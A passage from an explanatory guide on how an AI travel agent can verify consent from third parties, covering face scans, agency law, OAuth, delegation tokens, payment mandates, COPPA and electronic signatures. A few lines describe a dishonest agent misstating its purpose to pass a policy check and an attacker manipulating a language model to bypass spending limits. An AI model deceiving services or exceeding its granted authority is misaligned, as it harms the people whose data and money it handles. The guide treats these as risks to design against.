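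Two lawsuits against Meta show that voiceprint claims can depend on technical details and on who has signed up. Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims* reports that a federal judge let an Illinois woman's case continue because the parties still disputed whether Meta had obtained her voice recordings in a way that could identify her. Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'* reports that a judge dismissed a different claim because the plaintiff had agreed to Meta's use of his data when he opened his account. Larkspur couldn't use that defence against Ben, who never opened an account.

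NIST's rules lead to the same practical result. They require a service to obtain explicit informed consent before it collects biometrics and to keep a record of that consent. Larkspur would then hold two consent records for Ben, one for his passport number and one for the scan that verified it.

### Proof of personhood

Some checks are designed to reveal less about the person. A proof-of-personhood credential shows that its holder is human and has enrolled only once, without revealing their name. The best-known is World ID, from a project that Sam Altman co-founded. A device called the Orb photographs a person's eyes, and the system checks that nobody has already enrolled with the same irises. The person then keeps the credential on their phone.

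In a typical design, the credential contains a secret, s. When Ben wants to vote in an online poll, v, his phone proves that s belongs to some enrolled person without revealing which one. It also sends the code t = H(s ‖ v), where H is the kind of hash function that ties a passkey's signature to a request. If Ben votes again, his phone produces the same t and the poll rejects it. His code is different in another poll, so the organisers can't track him by matching codes.

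In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues argue for such credentials because, as AI gets better at imitating people, websites will otherwise have to choose between tolerating large numbers of fake accounts and demanding everyone's identity documents. They acknowledge that some people will be unable to enrol, others may speak less freely, and whoever issues the credentials gains power over who can take part online.

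Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, pointed out in 2023 that people can sell or rent out their credentials, and that a dishonest maker of scanning devices could create any number of fake identities. In May 2025 the High Court of Kenya ordered the project to delete the biometric data it had collected there, partly because it had offered people cryptocurrency for their scans, which made their consent invalid.

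For third-party consent, the greater limitation is that the credential deliberately hides the person's identity, which the agent most needs to know. It could show that a reply came from a person, but not that the person was Ben, and Ben could also let his own software use the credential. It would suit an agent that polls the residents of a large housing estate, if something else showed that they lived there. It would be less useful to Ana, who knows all three of her friends and whose agent needs to confirm which of them replied.

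### Is any step of the trip worth a face scan?

Sending Ben's passport number is the strongest case for a face scan, because the agent can't take the number back once it is sent. But Ben can get a passport with a new number far more easily than he can change his face. The scan would expose him to a greater risk than the one it reduces, and a phone call from Ana would be enough.

Dev's case is worse, since Larkspur would have to process sensitive biometric data to protect sensitive information about his condition, which it could leave out. On the hotel call, the agent needs the receptionist to agree to the transcript, but doesn't need to know who the receptionist is. If Carla brings her daughter, a face scan could confirm Carla's identity, but not that she is the girl's mother.

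For Carla's payment, the agent could send her the hotel's payment link instead of committing her to a share and verifying her consent to it. She would see the price and the refund terms, and pay only if she wanted to. Her bank may require a face scan before it releases the money, but she is already its customer and it has its own reasons to check. Larkspur only needs to know whether she has paid.

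## Accepting consent given through a delegate or another agent

Carla may never open the hotel's payment link. Instead, Ana might tell her agent that Carla has already agreed, or Carla's own agent might answer for her. A one-time code or a face scan isn't enough in either case, because Ana's agent needs to know both who replied and whether that person or program had the authority to agree for Carla.

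### Who may consent for someone else

A person can give somebody the power to consent for them, or the law can. An assistant has this power only if somebody gave it. If Dev's assistant at work manages his calendar, the assistant can accept dates for the trip but can't tell the hotel about Dev's insulin, because managing a calendar doesn't include sharing medical information.

The law usually lets parents decide for a young child, but they must decide in the child's interests, and their power shrinks as the child grows up. Under the GDPR, an online service that relies on consent needs a parent's authorisation for a child under 16, though member states can lower that age to as low as 13. A guardian's authority usually comes from a court order, and an adult can appoint someone to decide for them by signing a power of attorney. An agent's provider should read the document before relying on it,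 because many powers of attorney end if the signer loses mental capacity.

An employer can accept a hotel's terms for the company, but it can't consent to a face scan on an employee's behalf.

Co-owners can usually allow ordinary uses of shared property, but can't give away each other's share. Under American law on police searches, one resident can generally let the police into a shared home, but the Supreme Court held in *Georgia v. Randolph* (2006) that this isn't enough if another resident is present and objects. A similar rule would suit an agent that manages a shared photo album, which could act on one owner's agreement for something routine until another owner objects.

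Ana is none of these things to Carla. She may know which hotels Carla likes, but Carla never authorised her to decide. Even marriage usually isn't enough, though since 2023 German law has let spouses make urgent medical decisions for each other for up to six months. Having someone's data doesn't give you the power to consent for them either. Ana is able to send Ben's passport number to anyone, but she still needs his consent to share it.

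Ana can still pass on an answer that Carla has given, but before a non-refundable payment her agent should confirm it with Carla.

### What agency law adds

Agency law governs people and organisations, called "agents", that make deals for others. The term doesn't refer to software here. The relationship begins when the agent and the principal (the party the agent represents) both agree that the agent will act for the principal and under the principal's control. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) compares these rules with how computer scientists think about AI agents.

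**Actual authority** covers what the principal asked for and what the agent can reasonably take the request to include. In one of Riedl and Desai's examples, an agent must send a document overnight for at most $100, to arrive by 10 am. The agent may reasonably choose a $95 courier over the $75 postal service if the post has been unreliable. An agent who spends $150 has exceeded their authority and may have to pay the extra $50 themselves.

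**Apparent authority** protects outsiders when the principal's own behaviour leads them to believe, reasonably but wrongly, that the agent has authority. A company that makes an employee a vice president and prints the business cards may have to honour a large contract it never authorised. Carla could create this kind of authority by writing to the hotel that Ana is handling everything, but Ana can't create it by telling the hotel that she speaks for Carla.

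**Ratification** is approval after the fact. If Ana books a room in Carla's name without authority and Carla then accepts the booking, the law generally treats it as authorised from the start. Carla must know the important facts, and she can't keep the room while rejecting the price. An agent shouldn't count on ratification, because the agent would still be acting without permission at the time. Ratification is also of little use for privacy. Dev may forgive the agent for telling the hotel about his condition, but the GDPR required his consent beforehand.

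Finally, people who claim to act for somebody else give an **implied warranty of authority**, an unstated promise that they have the authority to do so. If Ana lacks it, the hotel can claim its losses from her, and Carla owes nothing. Riedl and Desai conclude that third parties therefore don't have to verify authority. That is reasonable for a hotel, which mostly wants to be paid, but it offers Dev little protection, since no payment can make his condition private again. The warranty also depends on having somebody to sue, and software has no money to pay damages.

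Riedl and Desai mainly criticize computer scientists for usually considering only the agent and its user, and leaving out the third party. A human agent who conceals the principal can become personally liable on the contract, which is a good reason to disclose who the principal is that software doesn't have. When bots book restaurant tables to resell them and nobody turns up, the restaurant has no customer to pursue. Riedl and Desai want developers to train agents to disclose whom they represent.

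They also want agents to be loyal. In their example, a shopping agent finds an item for $425 but chooses one for $450 because its provider has a deal with the seller. If the provider of Carla's agent earns commission from hotels, a yes from that agent is weaker evidence of what Carla wants, even if the price is within her limit.

### Contracts made by software

Software can't be an agent in this legal sense, because it can't agree to anything or pay damages. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) discusses a Canadian case in which Air Canada denied responsibility for what its chatbot had told a customer. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and held the airline responsible.

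Every American state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, one state's version of the act's rule on automated contracts, lets two electronic agents form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the terms they reached. If Carla's agent and the hotel's booking system agree on a room, the deal can therefore be valid even if neither Carla nor anyone at the hotel knew about it at the time.

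Under the rule, the deal can't be challenged on the ground that no human intended it at the time. But other law decides whether Carla had authorised this particular deal. *Anumati* describes section 14 as binding the principal even without their awareness, which is right for deals within the agent's authority but not for every deal the software might make. The federal E-SIGN Act, which also applies in New York, explicitly requires the software's action to be legally attributable to the person it would bind.

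Section 14 also lets a person make a contract with software, for example by pressing "book". Another section of the Act protects people who make mistakes when they do this. Suppose Carla types 20 nights instead of 2, and the hotel's system gives her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She can cancel if she tells the hotel promptly, returns anything she received and hasn't benefited from the deal. The hotel can avoid this risk by showing a confirmation screen. The protection covers only mistakes by individuals, so if Carla's own agent types 20, she generally has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which is less certain.

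European countries have their own agency rules, which differ in the details but lead to similar results. In the opinion piece *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*, Rida (2025), then a trainee lawyer, writes that an AI agent binds its user only within the authority the user gave it. If the agent exceeds that authority, the other side generally can't enforce the deal unless there was apparent authority, and the user may have a claim against the tool's provider.

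The EU has a more ambitious plan for proving authority. Its revised digital identity law, eIDAS 2, requires member states to offer citizens a digital wallet by the end of 2026. Rida explains that such a wallet could hold an official attestation that X may spend up to €100 on behalf of Y, and a shop could check it online. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) caution that the EU designed the wallet for citizens rather than agents.

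These rules cover contracts. The law on consent to the use of personal data is less settled, and the GDPR doesn't specify whether an adult may leave the choice to software. Ben's agent can safely pass on a decision that Ben has made. If it decides by itself to release his passport number, the provider of Ana's agent will find it harder to prove that Ben consented. For Dev's health data, the provider should get an express statement from Dev himself.

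### OAuth and User-Managed Access

OAuth 2.0 is the standard behind most "allow this app to access your account" screens. Ana used it, or something like it, when she connected her agent to the group chat:

1. Larkspur sends Ana to the chat company's authorization server with a list of the permissions it wants, such as reading messages. OAuth calls these permissions scopes.
2. Ana signs in there and approves the list. Larkspur never sees her password.
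3. The server gives Larkspur a short-lived code, which it exchanges for an access token. In current practice it must also present a secret it created at the start, so a thief who intercepts the code can't use it.
4. The agent sends the token with every request. The chat service checks the token and its scope before it releases any messages.

The agent can keep using the token while Ana is offline, until it expires or she revokes it. None of these steps involves asking Ben, Carla or Dev.

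User-Managed Access (UMA), an extension of OAuth, is closer to what Ben needs because it lets an owner set terms in advance for requests from other people. Suppose Ben keeps his passport number in an online document store, registers the document with an authorization server, and sets a rule that Solano Air may have the number for any trip he has confirmed. When Ana's agent asks the airline to fetch the number, the store issues a ticket for the request instead of releasing the number. The airline takes the ticket to Ben's authorization server and proves its identity. If the request meets his rule, the server issues a token for that document. Otherwise, it can refuse or ask Ben.

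Ben doesn't have to be online, and Ana's agent never sees the number. But UMA protects only the copy in Ben's store. His rules don't cover the copy he emailed to Ana in March, which is still in her inbox.

### A token from Ana is not consent from Carla

OAuth was built for apps that do one predictable thing. South and colleagues propose extending it so that a service can tell that it is dealing with an AI agent, whom the agent acts for and what the agent may do. Their design uses three tokens:

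- **A user ID token**, the kind people already use to sign in, identifies Ana.
- **An agent ID token** identifies her agent, and may describe its abilities and limitations.
- **A delegation token**, which Ana signs, refers to the other two and states what the agent may do and until when.

A hotel that receives these tokens can check the signatures, the expiry time and whether the booking falls within the limits, but not whether Ana understood what she signed or whether the model will behave as described.

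South and colleagues also explain how Ana could write her limits. Plain language is easy to write but ambiguous, so they suggest that a language model translate her instruction into formal rules, which she then reviews. They prefer rules about resources, such as which folders the agent can open, to rules about tasks, because an agent manipulated by an attacker still can't open a folder the rules don't allow. They acknowledge that users may miss errors in the translation, and that the company issuing the tokens could track which services the agent visits.

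The design solves a real problem for the hotel, but not the one that concerns Carla. In simplified form, the permission might contain:

```
{
  "user": "Ana",
  "agent": "Larkspur agent 7",
  "recipient": "the hotel",
  "may": "book one room for four people",
  "maximum_total": "€1,200",
  "expires": "Thursday 12:00"
}
```

Every field here records a decision by Ana. The signature proves that she made those decisions and that nobody has changed them since. If she added "Carla pays €280", the signature would prove that Ana wrote it, but not that Carla agreed. Stronger cryptography would only make it more certain that the statement came from Ana.

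Evidence of Carla's consent has to start with Carla or with somebody the law allows to decide for her. She could authorise her agent to accept a hotel share within certain limits by signing a verifiable credential, a digital statement that anyone with her public key can check. Her agent could then show the credential to Ana's agent without contacting a central provider each time. The credential format can also let her agent reveal only part of the statement, so the agent could prove that Carla has authorised it without revealing her address.

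### Payment mandates

The most detailed version of this idea is a protocol for purchases, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026) reports that Google donated AP2 in April 2026 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops sign-in standards. Google released version 0.2 at the same time, which added support for purchases that an agent completes while its user is away.

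AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds of signed permission, called mandates. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate covers how it may pay. Either can be "open", setting limits for a purchase nobody has chosen yet, or "closed", approving one specific purchase. If Carla's agent were to pay her share of the hotel while she was at work, the steps in AP2's *Flow Examples* would be:

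1. Carla gives her agent the task, and it drafts open mandates containing her limits.
2. A "trusted surface" shows her the limits, checks who she is and signs the mandates when she approves. This is a screen run by ordinary code, not a language model. The mandates name her agent's public key, so another program can't use them.
3. The hotel prepares a checkout with the price and terms, and signs it.
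4. Carla's agent signs closed mandates that contain a hash of that checkout, which ties them to its price and terms.
5. Her payment provider checks the payment mandates and issues a payment token. The hotel checks that the checkout is the one it signed and that it meets the limits in the open Checkout Mandate.
6. The hotel and its payment processor return signed receipts, which both sides can use in a dispute.

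These checks must run in ordinary code even if the hotel uses an AI agent, so that nobody can bypass a limit by manipulating a language model. AP2 is weaker when it also allows the agent's provider to sign with its own key instead of the user's. The hotel then has only the provider's word that Carla approved, which is little help if she and the provider disagree.

### Carla's €300 limit

Suppose Carla has authorised her agent to accept a share of up to €300 if it is refundable. Ana's agent proposes €280, non-refundable, and Carla's agent answers yes. Her permission has two conditions, and both must hold:

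(280 ≤ 300) ∧ (refundable) = true ∧ false = false.

The yes is therefore invalid, and Ana's agent must not commit Carla's money. Being €20 under the limit doesn't make up for the missing refund, since Carla never offered to give up a refund for a lower price.

Ana's agent can notice the problem only if it sees the conditions on Carla's permission. A bare "yes" from Carla's agent would have looked fine, so Ana's agent should also ask for the signed permission and check it in code. Carla may not want to reveal her maximum, because a hotel that knows she will pay €300 has little reason to charge €280. AP2 reduces this problem by putting the budget in the Payment Mandate, which goes to the payment companies rather than the seller. Without such a system, a payment provider or another service that Carla trusts could check the price and report only whether it is within her budget.

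Both sides also need to mean the same thing by "refundable". The refund could be in cash or as a voucher, and it could be available until the day before arrival or only for the first 24 hours. AP2 lets developers add new kinds of limit, but each needs a unique name, a data format and an exact evaluation method. Both sides also need to agree on what the price includes. If a refundable room costs €290 and the hotel adds a compulsory €15 tax, the share exceeds Carla's limit unless she has excluded taxes.

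If Ana's agent saw the conditions and paid anyway, Ana couldn't argue that Carla had misled her. Ana would have a better case if Carla had told her to "sort it out with my agent" and that agent had sent a yes without the conditions, because Carla might then be legally bound through apparent authority. But Carla still wouldn't have agreed to risk losing the money, and Ana's agent shouldn't pay on the assumption that Ana could win a dispute with her friend.

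The agent should look for a refundable room within the limit or ask Carla about this non-refundable one at €280. In AP2, the hotel can return an error that brings her back to approve the final purchase herself. She may well accept the terms once she sees the room. Her approval would cover only this booking and would not change her standing limit.

### Chains of delegation

Carla's agent might pass the task to a specialised hotel agent, which might use a third agent to pay. Each step is a link in a chain that must begin with Carla. Let link i grant the set of permitted actions Sᵢ until time eᵢ. The chain permits an action a at time t only if, for every link i from 1 to n,

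a ∈ Sᵢ and t < eᵢ,

and the party that received the previous link signed link i, and nobody has revoked it. Carla herself signs link 1. No agent can give away more than it received, so

Sₙ ⊆ … ⊆ S₂ ⊆ S₁.

Carla's agent could allow the hotel agent to accept refundable shares of up to €250. If the hotel agent then issued a permission for €400, its signature would be genuine but the permission would be invalid. A hotel that checked only the last permission in the chain would accept it.

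Narrowing each link isn't always enough. If Carla's agent lets two hotel agents spend €250 each, both stay below €300, but together they can spend €500. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from a company that sells such controls, points out that two simultaneous requests can exceed a spending limit if both are checked against the same balance. It proposes reserving the money before approving either request. AP2 forbids an agent to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one.

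Many agents today use their user's credentials, so a service can't tell the agent from the user. In the OpenID Foundation paper that recommends CIBA, South calls for "on-behalf-of" tokens that name both. In longer chains of delegation, an agent can ask a central server for a narrower token each time it delegates. This lets the server apply one policy everywhere, but makes every step slower. With token formats such as Macaroons and Biscuits, an agent can instead add restrictions to a token without contacting the issuer.

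That convenience makes revocation harder. Suppose Carla cancels her agent's permission at 10:00, but the payment agent already holds a token that is valid until noon. If the hotel checks only the signature and the expiry time, it will accept a payment at 10:30. Carla may still be legally bound by that payment, because apparent authority can continue until the hotel has reason to know that she has withdrawn permission. South calls revocation across such chains largely unsolved. Services can signal one another when a user withdraws access, but every service in the chain has to support these signals. A builder can limit the damage by issuing tokens that expire quickly or work only once. Before a non-refundable payment, the hotel should also check with Carla's provider that the permission is still in force.

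### Consenting to a service's terms

When Ana's agent uses a hotel's agent, it also needs the hotel's permission, which may come with conditions, such as not storing guests' names. An OAuth scope can allow the call, but it is poorly suited to conditions on what the caller does afterwards.

*Anumati* proposes three kinds of record for consent given through an agent. The service publishes a **policy document** with clauses that software can read. The calling agent returns a **consent record** stating, for every clause, whether the agent understood it and whether the agent disputes it. If the agent disputes a clause, the service blocks the functions that clause governs but can leave the rest available. Before each later action, the agent writes an **adherence event**, which cites the relevant clause and explains why the action is or isn't allowed. The agent must consent again if the policy or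 the agent's own model, tools or instructions change.

The protocol's designer, Ravi Kiran Kadaboina, had earlier built a system that recorded which version of a company's terms each user accepted. The records were precise, but the median user spent less than four seconds on the page. Software can at least process every clause. In a demonstration of the protocol, one agent asked another to analyse customer data under a policy that banned behavioural profiling. The protocol blocked a request whose stated purpose was profiling and allowed one for statistical analysis.

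The demonstration also exposes the main weakness. The calling agent states its own purpose, so an agent that called its profiling "statistical analysis" could pass. The agent also self-reports whether it understood a clause and which model it runs. Kadaboina accepts that a dishonest agent could create false evidence, but argues that an agent that acknowledged a ban and then broke it would be easier to hold to account. The paper leaves several attacks to later work, including copying one agent's consent record for use by another. An adherence event is therefore a useful log of the reasons an agent gave, but it doesn't prove that the agent complied.

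### What builders can use now

Otsuka and colleagues reviewed the available standards in April 2026 and found that methods for identifying software were the most mature, but no production-ready standard could trace a chain of several agents back to the person who started it. The Internet Engineering Task Force had a draft architecture for agent identity, but its security section was still a "TODO" placeholder.

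| Technology | Status | What it offers for third-party consent |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | Published standard, very widely used | Shows what an account holder allowed one app to do |
| User-Managed Access 2.0 | Published specification, much less used | Lets people set terms for others' access to data they control |
| Verifiable credentials | Published web standard, with EU wallets being introduced | Can carry a permission that the third party signed |
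| AP2 | Version 0.2 with sample code, and FIDO is continuing the work | Carries purchase limits, but excludes delegation from one shopping agent to another |
| On-behalf-of tokens for AI agents | Proposals built on existing OAuth standards | Would separate the user from the agent in each request |
| Delegation tokens (South and colleagues) | Research proposal | Would show which user authorised which agent |
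| *Anumati* | Research proposal with sample code | Would record how an agent handled a service's terms |

A builder can therefore rely on software to check a single permission from Carla to her agent, if both sides support the same format. If the permission passed through further agents, or Carla's consent arrives without the conditions she set, Ana's agent should ask Carla directly, in their chat or through an approval request on her phone.

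## Choosing a verification method

When Ana's agent asks Carla directly, it still has to decide how thoroughly to check that the answer is hers. Somebody else can answer for her if the check is too weak, but she may give up on a check that is too demanding, even though she would have agreed. The last column of this table refers to the US children's privacy rule (COPPA) and the EU's levels of electronic signature, two legal models of how much checking is enough.

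| Method | What it shows | Main way to fake it | Burden on the third party | Data it collects | Legal standards it can help meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation link with a button | Somebody with access to the address agreed | Taking over the account | A few seconds | The address and the time of the answer | Basic electronic signature; part of COPPA's "email plus" |
| One-time code | Somebody with access to the phone number agreed | Tricking the person into passing on the code | Waiting for a message and typing digits | The phone number and the time of the answer | Basic electronic signature; part of COPPA's "text plus" |
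| Passkey approval | Somebody who can unlock the private key agreed | Enrolling a passkey in the person's name, or using a shared device | Seconds with an existing passkey, longer without one | A public key and a signature | Possibly an advanced electronic signature |
| Liveness with matching | A live person who resembles the reference picture took part | Injecting forged video | Up to half a minute, and some people can't complete it | Face images, and often an identity document | COPPA's face-match method, if trained staff confirm the match |
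| Delegated grant | The person let somebody else decide within limits | Stealing a signing key, or exceeding the limits | Some effort at the start, then very little | The delegate's identity and the person's limits | Authority to make a contract; can carry any level of electronic signature |

Any of these can also help a company prove consent under the GDPR, as long as it can show exactly what it asked.

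### What verification can't fix

No verification method can make a misinformed or forced agreement valid. If Larkspur mistakenly tells Carla that her share of the hotel is refundable, a passkey and a face scan prove only that she agreed to a refundable share. The builder has to make sure the request is accurate and that people can safely refuse it before choosing a method.

Even genuine consent doesn't always permit what a company wants to do. COPPA forbids services from requiring a child to disclose more information than is reasonably necessary to take part in an activity. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the rule, says in its *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) that this ban applies even when a parent consents.

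### Parental consent under COPPA

COPPA applies to commercial websites and online services that are directed to children under 13, or that know they are collecting personal information from them. They generally need "verifiable parental consent" before they collect, use or disclose it. The method must be "reasonably calculated, in light of available technology", to ensure that the person who consents is the child's parent. The current text, in eCFR's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule)*, lists methods that meet this test:

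- a signed form that the parent returns by post, fax or scan
- a transaction with a credit card, debit card or other payment system that notifies the account holder
- a phone or video call with trained staff
- a government identity document that the service checks against a database
- multiple-choice questions that a 12-year-old in the household couldn't reasonably answer
- a photo identity document that software matches with the parent's face and trained staff confirm
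- an email or text message with a further step, if the service doesn't disclose the child's information

A service may use another method if it meets the general test. A service that checks identity documents or face images must delete them promptly afterwards.

Email plus and text plus are the lighter methods. After the parent agrees, the service must take a further step, such as sending a confirmation message or confirming by letter or phone call, and must tell the parent that they can revoke consent. A second message gives a parent who never agreed another chance to notice. The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2005) explains that a service may rely on a lighter check if it only uses the information internally, but needs a more reliable one before it discloses the information to the public or other companies.

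The 2025 amendments took effect on 23 June 2025, and services had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of them. They introduced text plus and added the multiple-choice questions, which the FTC had approved in 2013, and face matching, which it had approved in 2015. They also require separate consent for disclosing a child's information to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC says disclosures for advertising or training AI are not integral.

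Another amendment lets services check a parent's payment card without charging it. An organisation that certifies services' compliance had told the FTC that when services offered the card method, at most 11% of parents used it, even when they knew the charge would be refunded. The FTC expected more parents to use the method if there was no charge. The same organisation objected that children increasingly have debit cards. The FTC replied that it had seen no data showing this for children under 13.

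The FTC rejected a proposal to accept a single reply to a text message as parental consent. The child often supplies the parent's number, so the child may also send the reply. Ana's agent has a similar problem because Ana supplies Ben's number and wants him to say yes. If she were dishonest, she could give the agent the number of a second phone of her own and receive any one-time code sent to it. When the principal would gain from a false consent, the agent needs to reach the third party through an account or contact detail that the principal didn't supply.

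COPPA is also a precedent for applying a stricter check when information will leave the company. But it treats a child's name and passport number alike, whereas an agent should distinguish between them. Several of its methods are better at telling adults from children than at identifying a particular adult. For example, requiring a payment card makes it less likely that a nine-year-old is answering, but it can't distinguish Ben from his partner, who also has a card.

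COPPA's consent requirement covers only information that a service collects online from a child. It doesn't apply if Carla gives the agent her daughter's name for the booking, though other privacy laws may.

### Three levels of electronic signature

The EU's digital identity law, *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), sets out how strong a signature is instead of listing approved methods. It defines three levels:

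- **An electronic signature** is electronic data that a person attaches to other data, or logically associates with it, in order to sign. Ben's typed name under a request can be enough.
- **An advanced electronic signature** must be uniquely linked to the signer and able to identify them. The signer must be able to keep sole control of the means of signing, with a high level of confidence, and any later change to the signed data must be detectable.
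- **A qualified electronic signature** is an advanced signature that the signer makes with a certified device. It also needs a certificate from a provider that a supervisory body has approved.

Under the European Union's regulation on electronic signatures, a court can't reject a signature just because it is electronic or falls short of the qualified level. But only a qualified signature automatically has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. A recital in the regulation's original text leaves the effect of other electronic signatures to national law.

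A passkey approval may or may not count as an advanced signature. It can make later changes to the request detectable, but it identifies Ben only if somebody has reliably connected the passkey to him. He may not have sole control of the passkey if his partner can unlock his phone. Larkspur shouldn't advertise these approvals as advanced signatures without legal advice.

Qualified signatures should become easier to obtain because the EU's new digital wallets must offer them to individuals free of charge. Member states may limit the free signatures to non-professional use. EU law also makes the wallets voluntary and prohibits putting people who don't use one at a disadvantage, so a company that accepts wallet signatures needs to offer another way to give or refuse consent.

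The levels give an agent's builder another reason to tie each approval to the exact text of the request and to record how strong the evidence is.

The levels are little evidence of whether the signer consented freely. The regulation leaves the validity of contracts to other law, and the GDPR doesn't generally require a signature for consent. Only a human being can create an electronic signature under the regulation, so Carla's agent can pass on her signature but can't sign in its own right. A company can use an electronic seal, which shows where a document came from and that nobody has changed it.

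### When a stronger check is worth its cost

Neither legal model specifies how many genuine people a company should be willing to lose to stop one impostor. A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the trade-off.

Suppose that when Larkspur uses a confirmation link, 2% of its requests end in a false acceptance and it loses 5% of willing people, who give up or can't complete the check. With a passkey, the figures are 0.1% and 25%. Let V be the value of acting on a valid consent and H the harm from acting on a false one. The calculation assumes that nearly everyone Larkspur asks is willing, so it can treat both percentages as shares of all requests. It also assumes that V and H are the same for both methods, and that nothing is gained or lost when Larkspur gets no consent. The expected value of a request is then:

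- with a link, 0.95V − 0.02H
- with a passkey, 0.75V − 0.001H

The link is better than the passkey if 0.20V > 0.019H, that is, when H is below about 10.5V. If a valid consent is worth €10, the link is better for harms below about €105. At a harm of €50, the link is worth €8.50 per request and the passkey €7.45. At €500, the link loses €0.50 per request, while the passkey is worth €7.

The threshold is the extra share of willing people that the passkey loses, divided by the share of false acceptances it prevents:

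| Change to the example | The link is better while H is below |
|---|---|
| No change | 10.5V |
| Everyone already has a passkey with Larkspur, so it loses only 7% | 1.1V |
| Only 36% have one, and the passkey loses 67% in total | 32.4V |
| The link's false acceptances fall to 0.5% | 50V |
| The link's false acceptances rise to 10% | 2V |
| The passkey's false acceptances fall to zero | 10V |

The number of people who have a passkey matters much more than making passkeys perfect, because passkeys already prevent nearly all false acceptances.

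The 7% and 36% come from the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Passkey Index October 2025* (2025), which reports that 93% of passkey sign-ins succeeded at the participating companies, compared with 63% for other methods, and that 36% of accounts had a passkey. The 67% in the table is correct only if everyone without a passkey gives up. The FIDO Alliance promotes passkeys, and its figures concern people signing in to their own accounts. Still, they suggest that it may be optimistic to assume a link would lose only 5% of people.

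Surveys of passkey use can make this option look more available than it is. The FIDO Alliance (2026) found that 75% of people had enabled a passkey on at least one account, but a passkey for Ben's bank won't work on Larkspur's site. Many sites don't support passkeys. *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild* (2026) scanned sites from a list of the 100,000 most popular and found that only 11.3% of those scanned did. Even people who have a passkey for the site can face a delay when it is on another device and they have to scan a QR code (*Device-Bound vs. Synced Credentials*, 2025).

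A one-time code is a compromise between the two. In *DuoLungo* (2026), a usability study of the sign-in service Duo, 64% of the participants who had typed codes were fine with doing so, 28% disliked it but saw the security benefit, and 8% wanted to get rid of it. In the FIDO Alliance's data, methods other than passkeys, including emailed links and texted codes, took an average of 31.2 seconds.

Suppose a code has a 0.5% false acceptance rate and loses 12% of willing people, so its expected value is 0.88V − 0.005H. The link is best when H is below about 4.7V, the code is best between 4.7V and 32.5V, and the passkey is best above that. If sending Ben's passport number is worth €10 and a false consent would cost €200, H is 20V and the code is best. It is worth €7.80, compared with €7.30 for the passkey and €5.50 for the link. If Ben already has a passkey with Larkspur and the passkey therefore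 loses only 5% of willing people, its value rises to €9.30 and it becomes the best choice.

Two of the assumptions make weak checks look better than they are. The calculation uses a fixed rate of false acceptances, but fraudsters put more effort into requests that can earn them more. It also ignores alternatives to getting consent. If Ben can enter his passport number on the airline's site, failing to get his consent means a few minutes' delay rather than a lost seat on the plane. V should therefore be the difference in value between getting his consent and using the next best option, and that difference is often small.

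The formula also adds up gains and losses as if they belonged to the same person, but Ana may get most of V while Ben bears nearly all of H. Larkspur has no right to expose Ben to a large risk just because its service is very valuable to Ana. Larkspur should first exclude any check that leaves the third party with an unacceptable risk, and use the formula only to choose among the rest.

### Combining checks and stepping up

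Suppose an impostor has a 2% chance of passing each of two independent checks, and each check loses 5% of the people willing to consent. If Larkspur requires both checks, the impostor's chance falls to 0.04%, but Larkspur loses 9.75% of willing people. If it accepts either one, it loses only 0.25% of them, but an impostor who can try both has almost a 4% chance. When either check is enough, the two need to be about equally strong, because an attacker will choose the easier one.

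A second check adds little if the same theft defeats both. Anyone who has Ben's unlocked phone may be able to open his email and read his text messages, so requiring a link and a code could leave the impostor's chance at 2% and still lose nearly a tenth of willing people. The EU regulation's definition of strong user authentication requires at least two of something the user knows, something the user has and something the user is, and breaking one must not make the other unreliable. For Ben, a code and a phone call from Ana work better than two messages to the same phone, provided that Ana isn't the person the check is meant to guard against.

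An agent should start with the lightest adequate check and require more if:

- nobody can undo the act
- it involves sensitive data or a large amount of money
- the data will go to a new recipient
- the third party's contact details changed recently
- the principal would gain from a false consent

Jenkins and colleagues suggest that consent to highly sensitive decisions should require authentication instead of a yes-or-no prompt, and that developers can put hard-coded gates around certain actions. A builder could set a minimum check for each kind of action in ordinary code, so that the model can't accept a casual "sure" as consent when a passport number is involved. The agent could still ask for a stronger check than the minimum.

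Ben must pass the stronger check for the current request, even if he approved another one yesterday. If he fails, the agent may let him try again within the limit or offer another check of similar strength, but it shouldn't use a link instead.

Sometimes the agent shouldn't act at all. In the example, doing nothing is better than using a link once H exceeds 47.5V, and better than using a passkey once H exceeds 750V. In practice, the more common reason not to act will be that the person can't use any check that is strong enough. The agent shouldn't lower the standard just because Ben lacks a passkey. If it is unsure whether he understood the request or felt free to refuse, it should explain the request again or find a plan that doesn't depend on his consent, rather than add more identity checks.

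### Methods for Ana's trip

| Act that needs consent | Method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Send Ben's passport number to Solano Air | A passkey if he already has one with Larkspur, otherwise a one-time code to a number Ana has confirmed | Nobody can recall the number, but an impostor would gain little because it goes only to the airline |
| Tell the hotel about Dev's condition | The same check as for Ben, on a private page that shows the exact sentence the hotel will receive | The disclosure is irreversible, and health data needs explicit consent that Larkspur can prove |
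| Commit Carla to a non-refundable share | The hotel's payment link, which Carla completes through her own bank | Ana benefits if Carla pays, and the bank can authenticate Carla without relying on details from Ana |
| Transcribe the hotel call | A spoken "yes" from the receptionist before the transcript starts | The agent needs consent from whoever is speaking, so it has no identity to check |
| Give the hotel Carla's daughter's name and age | Carla's reply in her existing private thread with Ana | The details are limited, and Ana already knows that Carla is the girl's mother |

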